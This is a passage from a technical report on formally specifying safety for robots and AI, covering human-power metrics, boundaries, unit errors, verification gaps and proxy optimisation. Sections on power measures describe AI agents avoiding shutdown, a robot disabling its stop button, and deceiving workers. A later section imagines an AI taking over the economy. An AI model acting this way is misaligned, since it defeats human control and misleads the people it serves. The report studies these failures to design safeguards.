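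Turner and colleagues developed this measure for AI agents. They prove that in many environments where an agent can be shut down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. An AI system may therefore have reasons to avoid shutdown that have little to do with its goal. The same formula can measure a person's power if the modeller treats the AI system's policy as part of the environment.

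Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, want a robot to increase human power as its main objective. They define a goal g as a set of states that a person might want to reach. V(s, g) is the probability that the person would reach it from state s if they tried, given the robot's policy and the person's own limitations. The person's power, in bits, is

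W(s) = log₂ Σ V(s, g)^ζ

The sum runs over all the goals, and an exponent ζ above 1 favours reliable results. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes gives 1 bit of power. A choice between two coin tosses has four possible outcomes, but the person can reach each only with probability ½, so the sum is 4 × (½)² = 1 and the power is 0 bits.

The robot's objective combines this measure across people and over time. With Heitzig and Potham's settings, the robot at each moment prefers a lower sum of 2^(−W) over all people. Two people with 1 bit each contribute ½ + ½ = 1. If one of them drops to 0 bits, that person alone contributes 1, so no gain for the other can make up for the loss. In all five training runs of a small simulation, the robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step aside for a person whose goal it didn't know.

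Two more policies at the bench show where these measures go wrong. Under "lamps", the arm clears the bench as before but lets the person set three lamps to any of eight patterns. Under "menu", the arm disconnects the stop button and makes any of eight products on request. The calculations assume the person makes no mistakes.

| Measure | Keep | Clear | Lamps | Menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person can force a stop | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
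| Value after a stop | 3 | −5 | −5 | 3, if something else stops the arm |
| Empowerment | 2 bits | 1 bit | 4 bits | 3 bits |
| POWER, with a separate reward for each ending | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Heitzig and Potham's W, with goals that ignore the lamps | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 3 bits |

Every measure in the last three rows separates "keep" from "clear", which the reachability condition could not do. But empowerment is highest under "lamps", because it counts all 16 combinations of lamp pattern and ending. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that this gap can grow without limit. In its three-step example, if the robot lets a person flip one of seven useless switches, or none, at each step, there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 histories, or 9 bits. If the robot instead helps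 the person reach any of four goals, there are only 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised empowerment would offer the switches and block all four goals.

POWER has the same problem if the random rewards depend on the lamps. If the rewards don't depend on them, POWER drops to 0.67 under "lamps". In the table, Heitzig and Potham's measure avoids the problem only because its goals ignore the lamps. In each case, somebody has to decide which differences between states matter to people.

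The "menu" policy scores higher than "keep" on all three measures, although it removes the stop button. Heitzig and Potham expect this kind of behaviour from their robot. If it had a pause button and a destroy button, it would usually disable the destroy button, because a destroyed robot can't help anyone later. It might disable the pause button too if it judged itself to be very empowering. They add that a robot could gain more power than the people it helps, for example by doing research that only it can fully understand.

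A measure of options therefore cannot replace a working stop button, but a specification can require both. For instance, it could require that the person can always force a stop within three steps and still has at least 1 bit of power afterwards, counted over goals that matter. Only "keep" meets both requirements, and it leaves the person three endings to choose from after a stop, or about 1.6 bits. "Clear" and "lamps" leave only one ending, or 0 bits, and under "menu" the person cannot force a stop.

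A fixed minimum also protects against gradual loss better than a limit on change does. A rule that a person may lose no more than 0.01 bits a day would let them lose 2 bits in 200 days.

### What people know and believe

A measure based on perfect choices can greatly overstate a person's power. Turner and colleagues note that some policy would have the reader pick a winning lottery ticket, yet it would be odd to say the reader has the power to win. They therefore define a second version of POWER that counts only the policies an agent knows. In their example, there are five possible end states, but two can each be reached only by a single action hidden among an astronomically large number of others. With uniformly distributed rewards, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 0.50, one that knows how to reach three of the end states has 0.75, and one that knows everything has about 0.83.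 The arm could therefore lower a person's power without touching the tools, by hiding that another workshop could do the job.

Empowerment doesn't depend on whether people know what their actions do. Suppose a software update swaps the arm's "stop" and "faster" buttons without changing the labels. Each button still has a distinct effect, so the channel capacity stays the same, but a person who trusts the labels will speed up the arm when trying to stop it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a similar result for the information an outcome carries about a person's goal. In their example with two goals, the person succeeds 90% of the time with a normal interface and never with a swapped one, but the outcome gives 0.9 bits of information about the goal in both cases.

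Heitzig and Potham build human error into their measure. In their model, a person choosing among k options picks the intended one with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. The measure is highest at about k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). With β = 2 and ζ = 2, that is about six options. Twenty options would give the person less power, because they would choose the wrong one too often.

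Their measure also gives the robot a reason to label its buttons honestly. It assumes that people prepare for the worst action the robot hasn't ruled out, so the robot can raise their power by making commitments. But it can also reward the robot for deceiving people about one another. Suppose two workers could both finish sooner by sharing a tool, but each expects the other to keep it. If the robot falsely told each worker that the other was about to share, both might cooperate, and their measured power would rise. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the robot for differences between what people believe about one another and how they behave.

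All these results depend on the accuracy of the robot's model of the person. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore propose a check that an operator could run on records of actual use. Let p be the share of sessions in which people achieve the goal they were pursuing, and q the share in which a session would satisfy a randomly chosen goal. If all goals are equally likely, the outcomes reveal at least

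p · log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) · log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

bits about what people were trying to do. With q = 0.25, this is 1.37 bits at p = 0.9 and 0.21 bits at p = 0.5, so a falling figure could warn of gradual loss of control. The operator also has to check that p is above q, because the formula gives 0.42 bits even if nobody ever succeeds. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues advise against training a system on this figure, since that would corrupt it as a measurement. It also has a blind spot that training does not cause. If people give up on goals they can no longer reach, their recorded success rate may rise while their options shrink.

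### Boundaries

Andrew Critch, one of Turner's co-authors, and David Dalrymple have explored a different approach, which protects people from intrusion. People have boundaries, such as their skin, and many harms involve crossing a boundary without consent. One way to formalise this uses a Markov blanket, a set of variables B that separates an inside I from an outside E:

P(I, E | B) = P(I | B) · P(E | B)

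An observer who knows B learns nothing more about the inside by also observing the outside. For the person at the bench, B could include the skin, senses and muscles. A verifier could measure a violation by how much knowing the outside improves a prediction of the inside's next state that already uses B and the inside's present state. For example, if a drill enters the person's hand, the drill's position helps to predict the tissue damage.

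This approach requires no estimate of what people want, but the model must represent where each person's boundary lies. The approach also barely addresses control. A lie reaches a person through the ears, which are part of B, so it may not count as a violation. Locking the tools in a cabinet doesn't touch the person's body, so the "clear" policy passes unless the author extends the boundary to the person's belongings. A surgeon does cross the boundary, so the model also needs a variable for consent.

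### The Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis

Dalrymple hoped that conditions of this kind could be enough to prevent a catastrophe. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, which Dalrymple wrote as davidad, calls this the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis ("deontic" means concerned with duties and prohibitions). It holds that there is a set of features of finite trajectories that people can understand, each with a value of at most 0. If all the values are near 0, people can be reasonably confident that humanity is very likely to avoid an existential catastrophe. The hypothesis also holds that keeping the values at 0 is feasible with technology within the reach of science. A note from 2024 marks the post as largely outdated and refers readers to ARIA's programme thesis.

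A longer list of prohibitions makes a catastrophe less likely, but also makes it harder to find a policy that complies and still does something useful. Dalrymple was optimistic, largely because Critch and the mathematician Scott Garrabrant had made progress in formalising boundaries. The list also needs to cover far less than all of ethics. For example, people can protect hearing at a concert by keeping the volume below 80 decibels, without understanding music.

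Such a list can leave out major harms, such as cancer. A rule against crossing boundaries could require an AI system to prevent violence or a pandemic, because an attacker or a virus enters the body from outside. Cancer develops inside the boundary, and treating it means crossing that boundary, so the rule wouldn't require a cure and might forbid one. Dalrymple accepts this omission because the hypothesis concerns only existential safety, but it would be serious in a specification for a medical robot.

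Critics object that no finite list of prohibitions would be enough. Suppose an AI system takes over the whole economy and waits until people no longer know how to run farms and power stations. It then stops maintaining them, and people die without the system crossing a boundary. One reply is that the system has broken an agreement to support people, which amounts to theft and therefore a boundary violation. This reply works only if there was such an agreement and the model includes it.

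Dalrymple's proposal handles this better because it also requires a minimum of good things, such as enough resources for everyone to keep at least their previous standard of living. A policy that ends in famine would violate this minimum. But if the verifier checks only ten years and the system stops maintaining the farms in the eleventh, the policy passes. A requirement that people can still run the farms without the system would expose the problem earlier, while people are losing the skills.

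Each repair deals with one counterexample, and a critic can always look for another. The hypothesis requires only that some adequate list exists, so this doesn't refute it, but nobody has yet produced such a list. Dalrymple argues that the informal judgements people would otherwise rely on are inconsistent, and that laws have reduced harm by defining what is forbidden more and more precisely. The comparison with law is limited, because legislators can amend a law after it fails, but people may not be able to correct a specification after permanently losing control.

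Dalrymple also expected that if the hypothesis were false, people would find out before deployment. This seems right for feasibility, because the search for a policy that satisfies the list would fail, but it seems too optimistic for sufficiency. If the list omits something essential, the verifier can still prove that a policy satisfies it, and the proof won't show the omission. To find such omissions, the post proposes AI tools that search the model for trajectories that satisfy the current list but that people would strongly reject.

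## Units, types and what each symbol stands for

A list of prohibitions can cover every harm that matters and still fail if one of its symbols means something different in the model. In 1999 NASA lost a spacecraft because two programs used different units for the same number.

### The Mars Climate Orbiter

The Mars Climate Orbiter left Earth in December 1998 for a nine-month flight to Mars. On the way it fired small thrusters to slow its flywheels, and each firing slightly changed its path. A program on the ground calculated each firing's impulse (force multiplied by time) and wrote it to a file that the navigators' software used to estimate the spacecraft's path.

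According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the interface specification required newton-seconds, but the program wrote its output file in pound-seconds. One pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so for an impulse of 44.5 newton-seconds the file contained the number 10, which the navigation software treated as 10 newton-seconds. Sunlight pushed unevenly on the asymmetrical solar array, so the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected, and the small errors added up.

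The navigators had planned a closest approach of 226 kilometres above Mars. In the last week their estimates fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres, and an hour before arrival they fell to as little as 110. The spacecraft could survive an approach as low as 80 kilometres. Engineers found the unit error six days after losing contact, and the corrected calculation put the closest approach at 57 kilometres.

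There had been several chances to find the mistake. The spacecraft's own software did the same calculation in metric units and sent the results to Earth, but the navigators didn't know this until long after launch. Nobody appears to have tested the ground software from end to end. Format errors kept the file out of use for four months. Within a week of starting to use it, the navigators could tell something was wrong, but they relied on email instead of filing a formal report. The error was also hard to see in Doppler measurements, because these show only motion towards or away from Earth and most of the thrust was at right angles to that direction.

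Formal proofs of the two programs would not necessarily have helped. Engineers could have proved that the first program correctly calculates the impulse in pound-seconds, and that the navigation software correctly estimates the path from an impulse in newton-seconds. But a combined proof that uses one symbol, J, for the output of the first program and the input of the second assumes that the number means the same thing in both. Logicians call the link between a symbol and what it stands for the symbol's interpretation. A proof checker works only on the symbols, so it cannot detect that two people interpret J differently.

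### Four ways to misread the arm's rule

The robot arm's rule requires v to be at most 0.25 when d is below 0.5. Suppose a safety engineer enters the speed limit as 250, in millimetres per second, and the controller interprets it as 250 metres per second. The tool can never move that fast, so the controller never slows it down. The same mistake in a sensor reading is less dangerous. If the sensor reports 200 millimetres per second and the controller interprets it as 200 metres per second, the arm stops at once and somebody investigates.

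Positions depend on a frame of reference, which consists of an origin and a set of axes. The documentation of ROS, a widely used software framework for robots, describes two frames for Universal Robots arms that share an origin but differ by a 180-degree turn about the vertical axis. If the tool is at (0.6, 0) and a person's hand is at (0.6, 0.2), in metres and at the same height, they are 0.2 metres apart. But if the camera software reports the hand's position in the other frame, as (−0.6, −0.2), the program calculates a distance of 1.22 metres and lets the tool move at full speed.

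A value can also be out of date. If a reading of d is 0.9 metres but 0.3 seconds old, and the person is walking towards a stationary arm at 1.6 metres per second, the true distance is 0.42 metres. "Always" in the model may also mean only "at every sample". An arm that can speed up and brake at 2.5 metres per second squared can go from 0.25 metres per second to 0.375 and back between two samples a tenth of a second apart, while every recorded state satisfies the rule.

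Finally, the symbol may refer to the wrong thing. For example, d may measure the distance to the centre of a person's chest when the rule's author meant the distance to the nearest part of the body. If the person can reach 0.8 metres from the centre of the chest, the rule would have to apply whenever d is below 1.3 metres to keep the tool slow within 0.5 metres of a hand. This error differs from using a variable that everyone reads correctly but that is too coarse, and from deliberately changing a definition.

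### Types for units

Most programming languages treat 0.25 metres per second and 0.25 kilograms as the same number. Andrew Kennedy, in *Dimension Types*, extended a language so that each number's type includes its dimension, such as length or mass, and gave an algorithm that infers these types. A program may add or compare two quantities only if their types match. Multiplying two quantities multiplies their types, so a speed times a time is a length. If d is a distance and v is a speed, the compiler accepts "d < 0.5 metres" and rejects "d < v". Kennedy's thesis shows that programs that pass this check have no dimension errors when they run.

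Kennedy (1997), in *Relational Parametricity and Units of Measure*, proved the stronger result that the behaviour of a well-typed program does not depend on the choice of units. The arm's rule has the same truth value in millimetres, with 500 and 250 as the limits. But the truth value of "d < v" depends on the units. The comparison is false when d is 1.2 metres and v is 0.8 metres per second, but it becomes true if somebody records d in kilometres and keeps v in metres per second, because 0.0012 is less than 0.8.

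A checker that tracks only dimensions would have missed the orbiter's error, because newton-seconds and pound-seconds have the same dimension. The formula for the arm's speed limit, v = F/√(kμ), allows a similar error. The published stiffness of a hand is 75 newtons per millimetre. If an engineer enters 75 where the formula needs 75,000 newtons per metre, the limit rises from 1.35 to about 43 metres per second. Kennedy therefore recommends basing types on units if a program uses several units for one dimension. The compiler can then insert the conversion.

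Unit checking still misses some unit errors. Kennedy treats an angle as a pure number, because it is one length divided by another. A checker built on this view would accept a joint angle of 30 degrees where the program expects radians.

Later, when Microsoft was adding units to its language F#, Kennedy wrote on a company site that such checks would in all likelihood have prevented the orbiter's loss. That seems right if the programmers had labelled the thruster data as pound-seconds and the file's contents as newton-seconds, because the compiler would have found the conflict. But the two programs exchanged plain numbers through a file, and a compiler that checks each program separately would not compare their labels.

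Unit errors are fairly common in existing code. *Lightweight Detection of Physical Unit Inconsistencies without Program Annotations* (Ore, Detweiler and Elbaum, 2017) describes a tool that was run on 213 open-source systems with over 900,000 lines of code. The tool found inconsistent units in 11% of the systems, and 87% of its high-confidence reports were correct. Specifications need unit checking too, and *The Measurement Library* (Hocking and Aiello, 2018) provides it for PVS, a language and tool for writing specifications and proving theorems about them.

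### Types for frames and referents

The distance to a hand and the distance to a chest are both in metres, so unit types do not distinguish them. Xiang, Knight and Sullivan proposed "real-world types", which carry more information. *Interpreted Formalisms for Configurations* (Tang, Sullivan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an aircraft's altitude. A program may store the altitude as an integer called "alt", which could be −1 and might be in feet. A real-world type could instead require a non-negative number of metres above ground level. It could also record how old a sensor reading is or how large its error may be.

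For the arm, the type of d could be "metres between the nearest points of arm and body, at most 0.05 seconds old". If the camera software declares its output as "metres to the centre of the chest", the checker reports a conflict. If a programmer wrongly declares that same output as the distance to the nearest point, the checker accepts it, because it only compares declarations with one another and doesn't check them against what the camera software actually outputs.

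Tang and colleagues report that the original method found bugs in Java programs for systems that interact with the physical world. They applied it to the settings of Hadoop, a system for processing large amounts of data, and found previously unrecognised errors. For example, Hadoop's documentation requires one buffer size to be a multiple of the memory page size, but Hadoop doesn't enforce this.

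Labelling every variable with its frame takes work, and a simple commercial robot may have up to 81 frames, according to Kate, Chinn and colleagues (2021), in *PhysFrame*. Transform names can also mislead, since in ROS a transform from "map" to "odom" converts positions in the odom frame into positions in the map frame. PhysFrame infers the frames from ROS conventions, so programmers don't have to label anything. In 180 projects it reported 190 inconsistencies, of which 154 were real. The researchers sent 52 reports to developers and received 18 replies, 15 of which confirmed or fixed the problem. In one case, code converted positions from ROS axes to those of a mapping program but never converted them back.

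### Recording what a symbol means

A checker can compare declarations only if someone has decided what each symbol should mean. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, who studied software requirements in the 1990s, proposed recording this in designations. A designation is an informal statement that links a basic term to something people can observe. It should be precise enough for a reader to decide whether the term applies in a given case. For the arm:

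d ≈ the shortest distance, in metres, between the arm or anything it holds and the body of any person in the cell

To write the designation of d, the author must decide whether a workpiece in the gripper counts as part of the arm, and which person d refers to if two are present. Zave and Jackson wanted few designated terms, with the rest defined from them. For example, "near" can be defined as d < 0.5. This definition is not a claim about the world, so only the designation of d needs to be checked against the world.

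A tester can also check the program against a designation by measurement. Suppose the tester places a dummy's hand 0.2 metres from the tool and its chest 0.8 metres away. If the program displays 0.2, it agrees with the designation. A value of 200 suggests the wrong unit, 0.8 the wrong body part, and 1.22 the rotated frame described above. Moving the hand reveals any delay. The tester should repeat the check at several places, because the rotated frame gives the right answer when the hand is directly above the origin.

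The four-variable model, which David Parnas and Jan Madey set out in 1995, separates a quantity in the world from its measurement. Monitored variables, m, are quantities in the environment, such as the true distance to a person. Input variables, i, are what the software receives from its sensors. Output variables, o, are what it sends to the motors, and controlled variables, c, are the quantities that the motors affect, such as the tool's true speed. The system is acceptable if

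IN(m, i) ∧ SOFT(i, o) ∧ OUT(o, c) ∧ NAT(m, c) → REQ(m, c)

holds for all values of the variables over time. IN describes the sensors, SOFT the software and OUT the motors. NAT contains facts about the environment, such as how fast people walk, and REQ is the requirement. The arm's rule belongs in REQ, so its d and v should be the true distance and speed.

Suppose the sensor can be wrong by 0.1 metres and its reading is 0.1 seconds old. If the tool and the person approach each other at a combined 2.6 metres per second, the distance can shrink by 0.26 metres in that time. The software must therefore ensure that the tool is already slow whenever the reading is below 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.26 = 0.86 metres. An author who uses d for both the distance and the reading would write 0.5 and could still get a valid proof.

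The Mars Polar Lander sent no data during its descent, so nobody could confirm why it was lost. The most probable cause is that its software treated the signal from the leg sensors, an input variable, as if it were touchdown itself, a monitored variable. The four-variable model requires an engineer to write down how the sensors behave, including while the legs unfold, though the model alone doesn't prevent this mistake.

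### The embedding gap

If a neural network controls the arm, engineers usually rescale its inputs to a range such as 0 to 1, because networks learn better from inputs of similar size. The rule is in metres, but the network receives numbers without units. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024) use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect proofs about quantities in metres with proofs about the rescaled numbers.

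They divide the proof into three statements. Let e be the function that rescales the inputs and u the one that converts the network's output back into physical quantities. Φ is a property in physical units, and Ξ is a property of the bare network:

- If a controller satisfies Φ, the whole system is safe.
- If a network satisfies Ξ, then the same network with e before it and u after it satisfies Φ.
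- The trained network satisfies Ξ.

People can prove the statement about the system in an interactive theorem prover, where they guide the proof by hand. Automatic verifiers are better for the trained network. Some can handle millions of neurons, while an interactive prover can handle a few hundred. Neither kind of tool suits the statement that connects Ξ to Φ.

In Daggitt and colleagues' example, a network has to keep a car on a road 6 metres wide in a crosswind. The sensor can be wrong by 0.25 metres, so its readings range from −3.25 to 3.25 metres from the centre. If x is the current reading and y the previous one, the network's output f must satisfy

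|f + 2x − y| < 1.25

The network receives a = (x + 4)/8 and b = (y + 4)/8 instead of x and y. A reading of −3.25 metres becomes 0.09375, and 3.25 becomes 0.90625. Since x = 8a − 4 and y = 8b − 4, the term 2x − y becomes 16a − 8b − 4. The verifier therefore has to show that

|f + 16a − 8b − 4| < 1.25

for all a and b between 0.09375 and 0.90625. A road safety expert could check the version in metres but would struggle with this one.

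A mistake in the conversion can produce a valid proof of the wrong rule. Suppose the arm's network receives the distance divided by 4 metres and returns the speed divided by 2 metres per second. The correct rule for the network is that inputs below 0.125 give outputs of at most 0.125. If somebody copies the original 0.5 metres and 0.25 metres per second without converting them, the verifier checks that inputs below 0.5 give outputs of at most 0.25. In physical units, this allows 0.5 metres per second at any distance below 2 metres, so the tool can touch the person at twice the speed limit.

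In the Vehicle language, an engineer writes the specification once, in physical units, together with the rescaling function. The compiler then produces the versions for training, automatic verification and interactive proof. Without such a tool, engineers usually write the specification three times and judge informally whether the versions agree. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) describes exporting the specification to different provers. *Vancomycert* (2026) uses Vehicle for a drug delivery system and states the rules in ordinary clinical quantities. Whoever compiles the specification supplies, as parameters, the facts about the patient that the network doesn't receive. If one of these values were in the wrong unit, the proof would still be valid, but it would apply to a patient with different characteristics.

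Vehicle's types record how many inputs a network has, but in the car example both inputs are plain rational numbers without units. The printed specification also introduces one input as "currentPosition" and then calls it "currentSensor", although a position and its measurement can differ by 0.25 metres. The rescaling in the specification must match that in the finished product. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) point out in *The CAISAR Platform* that rescaling usually happens outside the network while the system runs, and that the standard format for verification problems doesn't record it. Most tools also reason about exact real numbers, whereas networks compute with rounded ones. CAISAR builds the specification's transformations into the network before passing the network to one of nine verification tools.

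### When a network computes the predicate

Unlike distance, a condition such as "a person is present" has no unit or method of measurement, so engineers often train a network to recognise it in camera images. Let p mean that a person is within reach of the arm, and let q mean that the network's output is "person". Engineers want to guarantee □(p → v ≤ 0.25). A verifier that has only the network's output can prove □(q → v ≤ 0.25), which does not cover cases where the network misses a person. To derive the first guarantee from the second, engineers also need □(p → q), meaning that the network outputs "person" whenever someone is within reach.

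Proving that would require a formal description of all images that contain a person, and engineers train a network precisely because nobody can write one. Alberti and colleagues note that such specifications are often impractical for images, so most research concentrates on local robustness. A network f is locally robust at an image x if

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε → f(x) = f(x′)

for every image x′, so small changes to the image do not change the answer. If the network misses a worker in grey overalls against a grey wall, a proof of robustness at that image guarantees that it also misses the worker in every nearly identical image.

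Testing can support □(p → q), but only statistically. If a network detects the person in all of 3,000 independent test images, engineers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1 in 1,000 under the same conditions. If people step up to the arm 50,000 times a year, that rate would still allow up to about 50 misses. Successive frames of one video are not independent, so 3,000 of them are much weaker evidence. The result also depends on whom the labellers counted as a person, as with the kick-scooter riders in the driving example.

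When the arm holds a large part between the camera and the person, q becomes false and the speed limit no longer applies. As with the wrist sensor's blind spot, a planner that searches for the fastest permitted motion can make this more likely, because it may favour motions that hide the person.

Engineers can reduce their reliance on the network by adding a light curtain, a row of beams across the entrance to the cell. They can then let the arm move fast only when nothing has crossed the beams since somebody last confirmed that the cell was empty. The main assumption is that nobody can enter without interrupting a beam. This assumption is easier to test than □(p → q), but the arm will also slow down for a trolley that crosses the beams.

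### Symbols in AI-written specifications

AI systems that write specifications have to choose symbols as well as combine them. A model in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) lists the actions available to a planner, with the conditions each requires and the changes it makes. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of AI translations into PDDL had the right meaning.

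Textbook examples in PDDL often use the predicate "clear" to mean that nothing is on top of a block. An AI system could reuse the predicate in a model of the robot arm to mean that no parts are on the bench, while the safety rule uses "clear" to mean that nobody is near the bench. A planner could then prove that the arm moves only when the bench is clear, but the arm could still hit someone standing at an empty bench.

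The benchmark figures do not show how many of the errors were of this kind. Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty. The survey covers work from 2022 onwards, so current models may do considerably better.

In *SecGoal*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the problem for security protocols, the rules by which computers exchange protected messages. They call it "symbolic mismatch" when the terms in a document differ from the names in the formal model. For instance, the document may say "shared secret" where the formal model has a key called K_AB. Their system therefore gives the AI model relevant passages from the document and a description of the formal model, including its roles, messages and variables.

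For the robot arm, the equivalent would be to supply the designations along with the variable names. If the program has both "dist_person" and "dist_min", an AI system cannot tell from the names alone which one is the distance to the nearest hand.

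## Harms that the model's variables are too coarse to show

Even if everyone agrees on what d measures, including its unit and the age of the reading, d can still be too coarse. If the model represents a harmful situation and a harmless one as the same state, as with the hot and cold nozzle, no rule written in the model's variables can separate them.

### The expressibility condition

Let X be the set of detailed states, S the set of the model's coarser states, and a the abstraction map, which sends each detailed state to the coarse state that represents it. Let H be the set of harmful detailed states. A rule about single states, written in the model's variables, amounts to a set B of forbidden coarse states. It forbids every detailed state that the map a sends into B. These detailed states form the preimage of B, written a⁻¹(B).

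The model can express the harm if some B forbids exactly H. Such a B exists if and only if

H = a⁻¹(a(H))

The right-hand side contains every detailed state that has the same coarse state as some harmful state, so it always includes H. If it includes nothing else, the rule B = a(H) forbids exactly the harmful states. If it also includes a harmless state, every rule must either forbid both that state and a harmful one or allow both, because the two share a coarse state.

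Designers of robot controllers use this condition when they divide a robot's surroundings into cells. *An Iterative Abstraction Algorithm for Reactive Correct-by-Construction Controller Synthesis* (2015) calls a division "proposition preserving" if any two states in the same cell agree on every basic statement in the specification. *Reactive and human-in-the-loop planning and control of multi-robot systems under LTL specifications* (2023) calls the same requirement "observation preserving". The coarsest division that meets it puts two states in the same cell whenever the same statements are true of both. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) uses eight such statements for a mobile robot, including "the robot is in the lab", so the coarsest division has at most 2⁸ = 256 cells. Designers must list the statements in advance, and if they leave out burns,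 the division may put hot and cold states in the same cell.

### Forbidding too much or too little

When the condition fails, an author can approximate H from either side:

B⁺ = the coarse states that represent at least one harmful state

B⁻ = the coarse states that represent only harmful states

A rule that forbids B⁺ prevents all the harm. It is also the least restrictive rule that does so, because any such rule must forbid every coarse state that might be harmful. However, it also forbids any harmless situations in those states. A rule that forbids B⁻ never interferes with a harmless situation, but it allows every harmful situation that shares a coarse state with a harmless one. For burns from the glue nozzle, in a model with only d and v, B⁻ is empty and the rule forbids nothing, because the nozzle might be cold at any distance and speed.

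A safety guarantee therefore needs B⁺. B⁻ is more useful for investigating a shift afterwards. If the log contains a state in B⁻, something harmful happened, whereas a state in B⁺ shows only that something harmful may have happened.

Sometimes the coarseness comes from a grid. *Robust Decidability of Sampled-Data Control of Nonlinear Systems with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) points out that grid cells need not follow the boundary of a region, so the labels on cells may have to be stricter. Suppose distances below 0.5 metres are unsafe and cells are 0.2 metres wide. The cell from 0.4 to 0.6 metres contains both safe and unsafe distances, so the controller can treat only distances of 0.6 metres or more as safe. With cells 0.03 metres wide, that threshold can fall to 0.51 metres.

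### An arm that measures distance to the torso

Suppose the sensor at the bench measures d to the surface of the person's torso, and the rule's author knows this. The person's hand can reach 0.7 metres from the torso. The model does not track h, the distance from the tool to the nearest part of the person's body. In this example, a state is harmful if h is below 0.5 metres and the tool moves faster than 0.25 metres per second.

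At d = 0.9, the original rule allows full speed, although an outstretched hand may be only 0.2 metres from the tool. With the hand behind the person's back, the nearest part of the body is 0.9 metres away and full speed is harmless. In general, h lies between d − 0.7 and d:

| Distance to the torso, d | Distance to the nearest part of the body, h | Moving faster than 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 m | Below 0.5 m | Always harmful |
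| 0.5 m to 1.2 m | May be above or below 0.5 m | Harmful or harmless |
| 1.2 m or more | 0.5 m or more | Never harmful |

With this sensor, the original threshold of 0.5 metres forbids only B⁻. To forbid B⁺, the author has to add the person's reach, as with the earlier measurement to the chest:

□(d < 1.2 → v ≤ 0.25)

This restores safety, but the area around the tool in which a torso slows the arm grows almost sixfold, from 0.8 to 4.5 square metres. If people at the bench normally stand with their torso 0.8 metres from the tool, the arm can never move fast beside them. A one-metre movement that took 1 second now takes 4, so a production manager may well ask to restore the old threshold.

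### Proofs that missed timing and electricity

Something similar happened in computer security. A modern processor often reaches a branch in a program before it has the data to decide which way to go. It predicts the direction, runs ahead, and undoes the work if the prediction was wrong. But the undone work leaves traces in the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data, and another program can detect them by timing its own memory accesses. *Spectre Attacks* (2018) showed that attackers can use these traces to read other programs' secrets on chips found in billions of devices.

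In an example from *(Dis)Proving Spectre Security with Speculation-Passing Style* (Arranz-Olmos, Barthe and colleagues, 2025), a program stores a secret in an array, overwrites the array with public data in a loop, then reads back the entry that held the secret and uses it as a memory address. If instructions run in order, the address never depends on the secret, and a verifier can prove this. But an attacker can manipulate the processor's predictions so that it skips the loop, reads the secret and accesses an address that depends on it. The processor undoes this work, but the cache still reveals the address.

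Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues (2019), in *Spectre is here to stay*, trace the problem to the abstraction that maps a processor's internal state to the state programmers reason about. The programmer's state consists of registers, memory and the current position in the program. The internal state also includes caches and predictors, so many internal states correspond to one programmer's state. A program can read a 0 or a 1 and then "forget" it, which leaves the programmer's state the same in both cases but the internal states different. The statement "the cache contains a trace of the secret" therefore fails the expressibility condition, because the programmer's state has no variable for the cache. Mcilroy and colleagues write that top minds overlooked these flaws for decades. They concluded that programming languages could no longer protect secrets on existing hardware, and Google's Chrome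 browser began to rely on separate processes instead.

The operating system kernel seL4 has a proof that secrets do not leak. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* states that the hardware model leaves out some channels through which information can flow, and that the proof does not cover timing.

Rowhammer is an attack on memory chips, which store bits as electrical charge in rows of cells. If a program reads one row many times in quick succession, bits in neighbouring rows can flip. *RowHammer* (Mutlu and Kim, 2019) reports that in 2015 researchers at Google's Project Zero used this to give an ordinary program the privileges of the operating system kernel. *SoK* (2022), a survey of attacks and defences, notes that the attack can break the isolation between programs even when the software has no flaw. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Rowhammer as a way attackers have hacked formally verified systems.

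A model can fail to predict Rowhammer even though it can express the damage. Suppose it has a variable for every bit of memory but none for charge or recent reads, and its bits change only when a program writes to them. An author can then write "no ordinary program changes the kernel's memory", and the verifier can prove it, even though Rowhammer can violate it on the real chip.

Complete knowledge of physical laws would not solve the problem either. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues observe that whether a molecule is toxic to people depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. Penicillin, for example, is harmless to most people but can kill someone who is allergic to it, although the same physical laws apply in both cases. A model that describes the molecule but not the patient represents both cases as the same state. To distinguish them, the modeller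 has to add variables for the body and estimate their values from data.

### Why optimisation makes omissions worse

Optimisation can make a rare harm common, as in the earlier example of Goodhart's law. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a theorem about when optimising an incomplete objective must end badly. They assume that:

- The state of the world consists of L attributes that a person cares about, and the person's utility U rises with each of them.
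- Resources are limited. A feasible state satisfies C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with each attribute, and every attribute has a lowest possible value.
- A robot maximises a fixed proxy that rises with each of J attributes and ignores the rest, where J is less than L.
- The robot keeps optimising until the proxy is as high as it can be, or grows without limit.

If the state converges, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score.

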